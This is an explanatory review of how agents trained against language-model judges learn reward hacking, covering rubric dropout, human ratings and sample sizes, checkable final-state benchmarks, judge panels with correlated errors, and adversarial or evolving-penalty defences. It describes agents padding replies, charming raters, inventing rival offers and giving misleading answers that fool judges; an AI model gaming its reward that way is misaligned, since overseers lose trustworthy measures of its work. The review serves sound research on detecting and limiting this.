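The researchers trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade them on unfamiliar questions. When the 8B model was trained on medical questions without dropout, its score from Claude peaked around step 240, then declined while its score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising, to 72%. The researchers also measured *overclaim*, the fraction of criteria that the training judge marks as met and the stronger judge rejects. The table gives averages for the 8B model late in training.

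| Criteria removed | Medicine: Claude's score | Medicine: overclaim | Science: Claude's score | Science: overclaim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 40.4% | 50.4% | 37.3% |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 38.9% | 56.8% | 29.8% |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 37.2% | 57.4% | 29.5% |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, Claude's score fell 16.4 points from its peak when half the criteria were missing, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. The model trained without dropout peaked at 67.5%, about 10 points more than either dropout version averaged late in training. Stopping training at the peak would have helped more than dropout did, but identifying the peak requires a stronger judge.

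Randomly removing criteria works less well when several are similar. If three criteria all reward a tidy summary and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed together in only 12.5% of steps. The study's *block dropout* removes similar criteria as a group, which raises this to 50%, and it improved Claude's score further.

Sotopia-RL has too few dimensions for dropout, which always keeps at least three criteria. SocialRL has 12 to 24 criteria per turn, so a researcher could try dropout there. But SocialRL already writes new criteria for every turn, which may provide some of the same benefit.

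Dropout also can't remove an error that every dimension shares. If the judge adds 0.1 to the goal, relationship and knowledge scores because a reply is warm, the average is 0.1 too high whichever scores dropout keeps. Grouping criteria by similar wording wouldn't reveal the shared error, because "reached the goal" and "learned something new" look unrelated. Researchers would have to find out which criteria the judge scores higher when a reply is only warmer or longer, and drop those criteria together.

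## How should people and checkable outcomes be used to test the score?

Only evidence from outside the judge can expose an error that affects all of its scores, because rearranging those scores cannot reveal it. This evidence can be ratings by people or outcomes that a simple rule can check.

### Rating one training run at several points

Researchers need human ratings of the agent before and after training, and preferably at some points in between, to find out whether training widened the gap. The scores in this example are invented.

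| Point in training | Judge | People | Gap | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6.0 | 5.6 | 0.4 | 0.70 |
| Middle | 6.8 | 6.3 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| End | 7.6 | 6.4 | 1.2 | 0.80 |

In the first half of training, people confirm 0.7 of the judge's 0.8-point gain. In the second half, they confirm only 0.1 of another 0.8-point gain. A researcher with ratings from just the start and the end would conclude that half of the judge's gain was real, and would miss that the later training achieved almost nothing.

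In Sotopia-RL, the correlation is highest where the gap is widest. In SOTOPIA-π, by contrast, the correlation fell from 0.76 for untrained Mistral to 0.58 for the finished agent. A study should therefore report both the correlation and the gap.

For a fair comparison, every version of the agent should play the same scenarios with the same partner, and the judge should score the same conversations that people rate. Researchers should also shuffle the conversations from all versions together before anyone rates them. If people rate the early versions' conversations in March and the late versions' in May, and become stricter in between, the gap between the judge's scores and people's ratings will seem to grow even if the judge hasn't become less accurate.

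Raters shouldn't know which agent they are reading. Wang and colleagues randomly assigned the tested model to either character and hid its identity from both the raters and the person who screened the ratings. An attentive rater may still guess which agent is which from their style, for example if one writes twice as much as the other.

When two raters differed strongly, for example by more than five points on the goal, Wang and colleagues discarded the ratings and collected new ones. This happened for about 20% of conversations. This screening removes careless work, but it also removes honest disagreement over ambiguous endings, where a judge is most likely to go wrong. Reporting the results with and without the discarded ratings would show how much the screening affects them.

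It helps to rate both participants. In SOTOPIA-π, the GPT-3.5 partner's human-rated goal score was 2.98 when paired with untrained Mistral and 5.55 when paired with the fully trained agent. The partner gained more than the agent and ended with a higher score than the agent. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the two sides reached agreement more often, but it could also mean that the agent concedes too much.

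Finally, raters should answer some questions that aren't in the judge's rubric, such as what the buyer is now committed to pay and whether they would let this agent negotiate for them. The buyer who had to take three phones would do badly on both questions.

### How many conversations?

The number depends on the smallest difference that researchers want to detect. *Power* is the chance that a test detects a difference that really exists. For 80% power and a 5% significance test, the usual approximation for comparing two agents is:

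conversations per agent = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / difference²

SD is the standard deviation of the human ratings, assumed to be 2 points. The cost column assumes two raters per conversation, each paid the US rate in SOTOPIA-π of $1.50 for a rating that takes up to 10 minutes.

| True difference | Conversations per agent | Pay per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 28 | $84 |
| 1.0 | 63 | $189 |
| 0.6 | 174 | $522 |
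| 0.3 | 697 | $2,091 |
| 0.09 | about 7,700 | about $23,000 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many conversations. Both human evaluations of trained SOTOPIA agents used 28 conversations per agent, which is enough to detect a difference of 1.5 points. With that sample, a real difference of 0.6 points would reach significance only about 20% of the time, and a difference of 0.09 about 5% of the time, hardly more often than if there were no difference.

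An independent calculation in *Mind the Style* (2026), a study of how a chatbot's style affects its users, gives a similar figure of 170 to 180 people per group for an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, which equals 0.6 points here.

The assumed SD may be too low. With 28 conversations per agent, an SD of 2 implies a standard error of 0.53 for the difference between two agents. Wang and colleagues report a *t*-value of 1.31 for a difference of 0.96, which implies a standard error of 0.73. With that much noise, detecting a difference of 0.6 would take about 330 conversations per agent.

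The benchmark can also run out of conversations, since the standard set-up provides only 140 per agent for the hard scenarios and 180 for all 90 scenarios. Wang and colleagues skipped human ratings for the full set because of the cost. By the same arithmetic, rating 180 conversations for each of their six agents would have cost about $3,240 in pay, plus platform fees, repeat ratings and screening. A company that trains models could easily afford this, though it is a lot for some academic groups.

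Small samples are an old problem in research on generated text. According to *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practices, the median human evaluation covers 100 texts. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) found that 100 summaries gave a power of about 0.20 to detect a slight difference between systems, and 500 gave about 0.50. For machine translation, Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, calculated that detecting a one-point difference on a 100-point scale takes at least 10,000 judgments, even from a perfect annotator. They add that detecting such a small difference may not always be useful. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) recommends calculating power before the evaluation, which would at least help researchers interpret a null result.

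A few dozen conversations are more informative about the gap between the judge's scores and human ratings than about which agent is better. If the scores and ratings each have an SD of 2 and correlate at 0.7, their differences have an SD of only 1.55. With 28 conversations, the 95% margin of error on the average gap is then about 0.6 points either way. That is enough to show that a gap of 1.4 is real, but not to distinguish it from 1.9. Detecting a 0.6-point increase in the gap takes about 105 conversations at each point in training.

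Researchers can also be more selective about which conversations they rate. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* suggests rating more of the cases where systems differ. To look for hacking, a researcher might rate extra conversations with unusually long replies, then give each of them less weight in the average so that the result still represents the whole set.

### Who should rate?

*Outside readers* are the usual choice. They see both goals and the whole transcript and are fairly cheap, but their scores differ a lot. Wang and colleagues asked applicants to score a test conversation and at first accepted only those whose scores were within two points of the average of four internal annotators. Few passed, and the researchers then also accepted people whose scores were quite different but whose written reasons made sense, after pointing out which instructions to reread. So sensible readers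 can disagree by more than the gap the study is meant to measure. Averaging their scores helps, as long as the same pool of people rates every agent.

*Project members* are easier to train to a common standard, and Yu and colleagues used four of them. But they may share the project's idea of a good conversation, which may also have shaped the judge's prompt.

The human partner in a live conversation knows whether she was persuaded, whether she felt pressured and whether she intends to keep her promise, which no reader can know. But she sees only her own side and can't tell how much the agent wanted, so she is a poor judge of its goal score. Yu and colleagues leave tests with live human partners to future work.

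A person who rates an agent after talking with it can be swayed by its charm. *Mind the Style* reports that in earlier research, changes in a chatbot's style often shifted outcomes such as trust and satisfaction by 0.25 to 0.40 standard deviations. On a scale with a standard deviation of 2, that would be 0.5 to 0.8 points, as large as many of the gains from training. Those studies didn't measure goal achievement, but they suggest that a pleasant agent could earn better ratings without getting better results.

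In the tests described earlier, flattery swayed people much less than it swayed language models, but people preferred longer answers almost as strongly as the models did. A gap of zero therefore doesn't rule out padding.

*Domain experts* are useful when a layperson can't recognise a good result. For example, a housing lawyer can see that a tenant gave up a legal right in a settlement with a landlord, when a lay reader may see only that they settled. Experts would probably cost more, so it may be best to have them rate a small sample to check the cheaper raters' judgments.

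Readers can judge how close the agent came to its goal, the partner can report how the agent treated her, and an expert can judge whether the deal was good. Averaging their ratings into one score would hide disagreements worth investigating.

### Outcomes that a rule can check

People don't need to rate whether something happened if the simulation records it. For a sale, the simulation could require each side to enter the agreed price in a form and count the deal only if the numbers match. A sale that the seller announced at $450 wouldn't count until the buyer entered $450 too. For a meeting, both sides could sign a schedule, which a program would compare with their calendars.

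Researchers can then use the rule to test the judge. If 100 bicycle negotiations end below the seller's reservation price and the judge gives 30 of them a 7 or higher, its false-positive rate for bad deals is 30%. If the rate was 10% before training and is 30% afterwards, the agent has become better at making bad deals look good to the judge.

Secrets are harder to check. SOTOPIA has scenarios in which each participant must share a secret without revealing whose it is. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 often repeated the secret in the exact words of its profile, while GPT-4 attributed it to "a friend of mine". A program that searches for the profile's wording would catch GPT-3.5's copying, but it could miss a paraphrase and couldn't tell whether the speaker had hidden whose secret it was. The behaviour-cloned agent usually didn't mention a secret at all. A rule that checks only for leaks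 would give it full marks in those cases, even though it hadn't shared the secret as the task required.

### Benchmarks that check the final state

Customer service has the most developed tests of this kind. Sierra, a company that builds customer service agents, launched τ-bench in June 2024. In this test, a language model plays a customer with a request, and the agent talks to the customer, uses software tools to look up and change records, and must follow company policy. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) explains that a known correct sequence of tool calls produces a target database, and the agent succeeds only if the database ends up in an equivalent state. Falsely claiming success therefore does not raise the agent's score.

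Sierra's *τ-voice* applies the same check to 278 tasks in spoken conversation. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, has scored models on τ³-Banking, a newer set of tasks in the same family. Qwen3.8 Max scored highest at 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 at 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5%. Artificial Analysis lists the cheapest models at $0.00 per task after rounding.

A rule is only as reliable as the tasks and target states it depends on. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, says that τ-bench still contains tasks that are unsolvable or have no single correct answer, even after revisions, and that its way of combining scores overestimates some models. Sierra says its latest release includes corrections from users.

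An agent can also reach the right state for the wrong reason. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) tested agents with difficult customers and excluded eight tasks in which the correct solution was to transfer the customer to a human. Agents transferred difficult customers far too readily, so they would have passed these tasks without working out that a transfer was right. An agent trained on such tasks could learn to transfer any difficult customer, which would be reward hacking even though no judge was involved.

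Chance still affects checkable outcomes. *Divergent Paths* (2026) ran three models 50 times on each of 200 tasks from a later version of the benchmark. GPT-5-mini had both successes and failures on 123 of the tasks, Qwen3-Next on 111 and DeepSeek-V3.2 on 94. To detect a rise in success from 50% to 60% with 80% power, researchers would need about 390 conversations per agent, though they wouldn't have to pay people to read them.

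The simulated customer is another source of error, since the agent can't solve a problem that the customer never explains. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* uses a language model to check that the customer conveyed all the necessary information. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares real people with simulated customers on the same 165 tasks. A similar study of bargaining could show whether an agent gets prices as good from human sellers as from simulated ones, without asking the human sellers to rate anything.

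### Goals that leave no record

A final-state check works only if success changes something that the simulation stores. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* had to leave out tasks where the customer only wanted information, because answering a question doesn't alter the database. Many social goals have the same problem. In one scenario that Wang and colleagues generated for training, two friends have fallen out, and one must apologise and say they want to repair the friendship while leaving room for the other's feelings. A program could detect an apology, but not whether it was a good one or whether the friendship recovered.

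People have to judge whether someone was comforted, earned trust or showed respect, because a rule can't check these goals. Persuasion falls in between. A friend's promise to join a trip is on record, but the trip takes place after the episode ends. In a study with people, researchers could wait and see who turns up. Getting a fair price from a friend without hurting her feelings is also partly checkable, since a rule can check the price and people can judge how she feels.

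*Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026) offers a compromise for settings without a real database. A language model keeps a running record, called a proxy state, of what has changed, and a judge calibrated with human experts checks the final record. For the phone sale, the record might list each offer, who made it and whether the other side accepted. This should make it harder for a warm closing message to influence the verdict, but the record can still be wrong because a model writes it. If the model records "that could work" as an acceptance, the judge will base its verdict on that error.

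### What to spend the ratings on

Human ratings are safest when used to test the agent after training. They provide independent evidence because the agent had no chance to adapt to them, but they come after the money for training has been spent.

Ratings can also *recalibrate* the judge. The simplest correction subtracts the average gap:

estimated human mean = judge's mean on all conversations − average gap in the rated ones

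If the judge gives an agent an average of 7.8 over 1,000 conversations, and scores the rated sample an average of 1.5 points higher than people do, the estimated human score is 6.3. When the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.7 with human ratings, and there are plenty of judge scores, about 105 rated conversations per agent give as precise an estimate as 174 would without the judge. With the correlation of 0.58 that Wang and colleagues found for their finished agent, it takes about 146. Below 0.5, the estimate is less precise than one from the human ratings alone.

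The gap has to be measured on the agent being tested. In the invented training run above, a correction measured at the start would subtract 0.4 and leave the final agent overrated by 0.8. Subtracting a constant also doesn't change what GRPO reinforces. Improving training would take many more ratings, enough to identify which behaviours the judge overrates.

A third use is to stop training when the gap grows. In the example, this would have avoided the wasted second half of training. However, noise can cause false alarms. If researchers run ten independent checks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 40%. Requiring two alarms in a row would reduce this risk. Checking five versions with 105 conversations each would cost about $1,575 in pay at the SOTOPIA-π rate. Researchers who choose the best version by its human ratings also need fresh ratings for the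 final test, because luck probably raised that version's original ratings a little.

People could also supply the reward, but this is expensive. Yu and colleagues trained for about 3,000 steps with 16 candidate replies per prompt. If each step used one prompt, people would have to rate 48,000 replies, which would cost $72,000 at $1.50 each. Rating a single reply should cost less than rating a whole conversation, though the rater still has to read what came before. Training a reward model on a smaller set of human ratings would be cheaper, but an agent could exploit its errors just as it exploits the errors of a model trained on a judge's scores. Training on the likelihood of real human replies requires no ratings, but the agent copies people's mistakes, as already described.

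A measure loses much of its value as a test once an agent is trained on it. An agent trained on human ratings may learn to charm the raters, and more ratings from the same kind of people wouldn't reveal this, so its prices need checking too. If the agent is trained on price instead, it may learn to invent rival offers. Its prices would look excellent, so people need to read its conversations.

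## Do panels of judges and adversarially trained judges help?

Paying people to score every conversation in training is too expensive, and many social goals can't be checked by a rule. Researchers have therefore tried to make the automatic reward harder to exploit. One approach is a *judge ensemble*, which combines the scores of several judges into one reward. The other is *adversarial training*, which uses a second model to search for the judge's mistakes and trains the judge on them. Both have delayed reward hacking in other tasks, but neither has eliminated it. No published study seems to have used either one to train an agent on social goals.

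### Four ways to combine scores

Suppose five judges score the padded offer from the phone sale, and the negotiation deserves a goal score of 5. The table uses invented scores to show what happens when the padding fools one judge, three judges or all five.

| Rule | One fooled: 5, 5, 5, 5, 9 | Three fooled: 5, 5, 7, 7, 7 | All fooled: 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.8 | 6.2 | 7 |
| Median | 5 | 7 | 7 |
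| Minimum | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 4.2 | 5.2 | 7 |

The median filters out one bad score but fails once most judges are wrong, while the minimum works as long as at least one judge scores correctly. The last rule penalises disagreement, so when only one judge is fooled, the padded offer scores lower than it should, which would discourage padding. If all five judges make the same mistake, every rule gives a 7.

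The two cautious rules, the minimum and the mean minus the standard deviation, can also favour bland behaviour. Suppose a firm offer deserves a 7, and four judges give it that score, but a fifth marks it down to 3 as rude. A bland offer gets a 5 from every judge, so it scores 5 under any of the rules. The firm offer scores higher than that under the mean (6.2) and the median (7), but lower under the minimum (3) and the mean minus the standard deviation (4.6). Training with either cautious rule would therefore teach the agent to make the bland offer. This is a drawback in negotiation, where language models often concede too much already.

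### Why independence matters

A panel of judges reduces errors only if the judges make different ones. Suppose five judges vote on whether a buyer reached its goal, and each is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in about 6% of cases. If they are all wrong about the same conversations, the majority is wrong in 20% of cases, the same as a single judge.

Real panels fall in between. If half of each judge's errors come from a trick that fools every judge and the other half are independent, the majority is wrong in about 11% of cases. Adding judges would reduce only the independent errors, so the error rate could not fall below 10%.

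These percentages describe conversations before training. An agent that learns the shared trick can use it in nearly every conversation, and the panel will then be wrong nearly every time. The panel's exposure therefore depends on how often a behaviour fools the panel as a whole.

### How independent are language models?

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on judging whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority view of 100 human annotators as the correct answer. All nine models were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

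A standard formula converts the average correlation between judges' errors, *ρ*, into an effective number of independent judges:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

Kohli measured a correlation of 0.391 between judges' errors, so the panel of nine was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Better weighting of the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors. Still, researchers need human labels to find out which judge is best, so a panel can be a sensible choice when they have none.

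Kohli also cites a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models. On some benchmarks, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

Using judges from different companies doesn't solve the problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had several panels choose the better response in each of 400 pairs with known answers.

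| Panel | Average accuracy of a judge | Error correlation | Effective number of judges | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three frontier models from different companies were the most accurate, but their errors were also the most alike. Errors by frontier models and small open models were only weakly correlated (0.07), so combining the two kinds gave the most independent panel. This mixed panel was less accurate than the three frontier models on the first set, but more accurate on a second set of 300 pairs about safety (71.3% against 68.0%).

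Some of the shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong, every good judge will appear to make the same error. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that independent noise in the reference looks exactly like an error shared by all judges. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels at random hardly changed the correlation for their main panel of small models. Label errors could have a larger effect for the frontier models, because those models make so few errors of their own.

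None of these measurements cover social goals or scores from 0 to 10. Judges may share even more errors on social goals, because many language models have been trained to be agreeable in the same way, but nobody has measured this.

### Why disagreement can't reveal a shared error

When all five judges give the padded offer a 7, it may deserve a 7, or it may deserve a 5 and all five may have scored it two points too high. The scores are identical in both cases. Afrin and Shihab prove that this holds in general, so no calculation on the panel's scores alone can detect an error that all the judges share.

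They also show how searching for high scores magnifies the errors that remain. Suppose an agent writes *K* replies and keeps the one with the highest average score from the panel. If the judges' errors have no extreme outliers, the average amount by which that score overstates the reply's quality is at most

√(2 × *v* × ln *K*)

Here *v* is the variance of the panel's average error. The table is based on an assumed standard deviation of one point for each judge's errors and on the correlation of 0.56 from the three frontier models.

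| | Best of 16 replies | Best of 256 replies |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| Five judges, correlation 0.56 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| Five independent judges | 1.1 | 1.5 |

These are upper limits, but they suggest why a panel delays hacking without preventing it. For the same number of replies, five correlated judges have a lower limit than one judge, but their limit for 256 replies is higher than the single judge's limit for 16. The theory covers choosing among replies. Reinforcement learning also changes which replies the agent writes, so the guarantee may fail.

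A panel could even strengthen a shared bias under GRPO, as averaging several dimensions can. Averaging the judges' scores reduces their independent noise but not their shared bias, so the bias has more influence on the advantage.

### Reward-model ensembles

Most experiments on training against several scorers have used reward models that learned from preferences between responses. In 2023, Coste, Anwar and colleagues trained several such models and combined their scores cautiously, either by taking the lowest score or by subtracting a penalty when the models disagreed (*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*). This reduced over-optimisation, in which the reward keeps rising while quality stalls or falls.

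Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested ensembles of reward models both in reinforcement learning and for picking the best of several replies. They found that optimising against one reward model didn't necessarily raise the score from another, even when both had learned from the same data. Ensembles beat single models, and they helped more when their members had separate pretraining (the long first stage of training, on general text) than when the members differed only in the final fine-tuning. Some hacks still worked against every ensemble because all the members made similar errors.

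Researchers then looked for ensembles that need less compute. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes how Ramé and colleagues averaged the weights of several reward models into one in 2024. Other ensembles share one large network and give each member only a small output layer. *UMM-RM* (2025) reports that giving each member its own small set of trainable weights inside the network works better against hacking. This fits the finding about pretraining, since members that share most of their network probably share many of its errors.

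Later work has also cast doubt on the disagreement penalty. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, measured how two reward models' disagreement about a reply correlated with its quality, as judged by a stronger model. The correlation was only −0.05 for ordinary replies, so the penalty would mostly have added noise, but it was −0.70 for replies written to exploit one of the models. A disagreement penalty should therefore work best against strange replies, and may do little against a buyer who is slightly too warm.

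Afrin and Shihab compared six ways of using five scorers to choose among 32 answers to mathematics problems. None worked clearly better than taking the plain mean of the scores. Using five scorers instead of one raised the chance of choosing a correct answer by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8) and reduced how much the scores overstated quality. But the model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems, so this test is weak evidence about which rule is best.

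### Training a judge on its mistakes

Adversarial training looks for a judge's errors before an agent can exploit them. Bukharin and colleagues did this with reward models:

1. They chose a target model to improve and a second reward model as a reference.
2. They trained an attacker, itself a language model, to write replies that scored high with the target and low with the reference. To earn the full reward, a reply also had to beat the target's average score for ordinary replies.
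3. They kept the replies on which the two models disagreed unusually strongly.
4. They paired each one with a good ordinary reply and labelled the ordinary reply as better.
5. They added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original data, retrained the target from scratch and attacked it again.

After two rounds, the attacks stopped working. In the more realistic of the two experiments, agents trained against the improved model kept getting better for two to three times as many steps as with ordinary training. Their peak quality rose only slightly, so the main benefit was that quality declined later. The method used three times as much computing time, 672 GPU-hours against 224. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the agents worse, perhaps because the attacker's replies were too similar to one another.

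The method also showed that large reward models were vulnerable. Human raters confirmed that the attacker had found worse replies with higher scores in 79% to 100% of sampled cases, depending on which of three leading models it attacked.

Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss errors that all the reward models share. If the judge and the reference model both overrate a padded offer by two points, the difference between their scores doesn't change, so the attacker isn't rewarded for writing padded offers. For the phone sale, the reference could be the price instead of another model. The attacker would then look for conversations in which the buyer pays too much but the judge gives a high score, including those that every judge would overrate. This has apparently not been tried, and it would work only for goals with a checkable outcome.

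Two other methods include an opponent in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), two copies of a model argue before a weaker judge, which picks the winner. The paper measures hacking as a decline in the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. When the judge is scoring a negotiation, the opposing copy could point out that the seller never accepted the price, but it might also argue persuasively for the wrong verdict. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) trains the judge and the generator together. Performance repeatedly dropped and recovered on one task, writing grant proposals, and some tasks needed a judge much larger than the generator.

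### Penalties that change during training

The test closest to a social conversation comes from counselling. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write a counsellor's next reply. The reward model predicted which replies clinical psychologists would prefer. When the model was trained on this reward alone, about 60% of its replies eventually began with "Okay", up from almost none, and many repeated the same kinds of question.

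To counter such habits, the researchers had a large language model read 32 replies every five training steps and look for suspicious patterns that training was reinforcing. It could add one penalty at a time, and a smaller judge subtracted half a point from any reply that matched a penalty. A penalty was removed once none of the sampled replies triggered it.

| Training | Best score on counselling benchmark | Average score late in training |
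|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 |
| Reward model and changing penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 |

GLM 5.2 both scored this benchmark and wrote the penalties, so it might have favoured replies without the patterns it had named. But a different judge, Kimi K3, gave scores with a similar difference late in training, 4.05 against 3.59. The comparison includes no human ratings. The method also can't stop a habit from starting, because a pattern has to appear in several replies before the method can detect it.

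Baldo and colleagues then tried to fix the reward model. They added about 15,000 pairs showing the discovered habits to the original 30,000 and retrained it. Its accuracy on the test set barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%, and a new agent still exploited it, mostly in new ways. Bukharin and colleagues had better results from retraining, but they used an attacker built to find errors and repeated the process. The counselling result suggests that retraining on examples of known exploits isn't enough.

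Letting the agent talk with a simulated patient over several turns didn't prevent hacking either. The reward model received the agent's earlier replies, including their repetition, but the reward still rose while the benchmark score fell. Changing penalties helped there too.

### A panel that only checks

A reference panel is a held-out judge made up of several models. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* used a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to grade answers to 300 test questions in each subject every 25 training steps. When the training judge's score keeps rising and the panel's score doesn't, researchers can stop training, return to an earlier version of the agent or replace the training judge.

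Like any held-out judge, the panel can miss hacking if it shares the training judge's weaknesses. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that agents trained against reasoning judges learned to give misleading answers that also scored well on benchmarks with judges as strong as GPT-4.1. The paper calls for judge ensembles and adversarial training in response.

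The correlations Hossain and colleagues measured suggest that a panel of frontier models should be a good check on a small open judge, because the two share few errors. The panel is probably a weaker check on a frontier judge such as GPT-5, the only judge Jiang and colleagues used to reward their social agents.

### The gap for social goals

The other social studies also used one source of reward at a time. Wang and colleagues had one model score all six of SocialRL's dimensions. Yu and colleagues tested their finished agent with five judges, but only GPT-4o supplied the labels for its training. Their test can't show what an agent would learn if all five judges supplied the reward, because that agent could adapt to whatever all five overrate.

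*Teaching LLM to be Persuasive* (2025) comes closest to a combined reward for a social goal. It trains an agent to persuade and negotiate in a business setting, using a reward model as the main signal. A language model judge and a set of fixed rules can adjust the reward only within limits, which cap how much the agent can gain by fooling the judge. However, the reward model, judge and rules measure different things, so they aren't a panel of judges checking each other on the same question.

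### What a panel costs

Price alone doesn't explain the lack of tests. Suppose a training run scores 48,000 conversations, each with a 3,000-token transcript and a 300-token verdict. At the prices in *Rubric Dropout*, GPT-4o-mini would cost about $30, Claude Sonnet 4.6 about $650, and five judges at Sonnet's price about $3,200. Price can be an obstacle for larger runs. A single pass through the training data in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* meant scoring 1.2 million replies, and both cost and rate limits ruled out Claude Opus 4.5 as the training judge.

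A panel could instead label a fixed set of conversations once, and a reward model could learn to predict the average score. *JudgePanel* (2026) similarly trains one compact judge to reproduce the deliberation of several models. Using a single model saves money, but that model also learns the errors that the panel's members share.

Strict panels can also slow learning. If each of five judges independently rejects 10% of good conversations, all five accept only 59% of them. An agent that needs unanimous approval would get no reward for the other 41% and would need more conversations to learn the same skill.

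Using the panel only as a check avoids this problem and requires far fewer judge calls. Three judges grading 300 conversations at ten points in training make 9,000 calls, compared with 144,000 if they score every conversation in the run.
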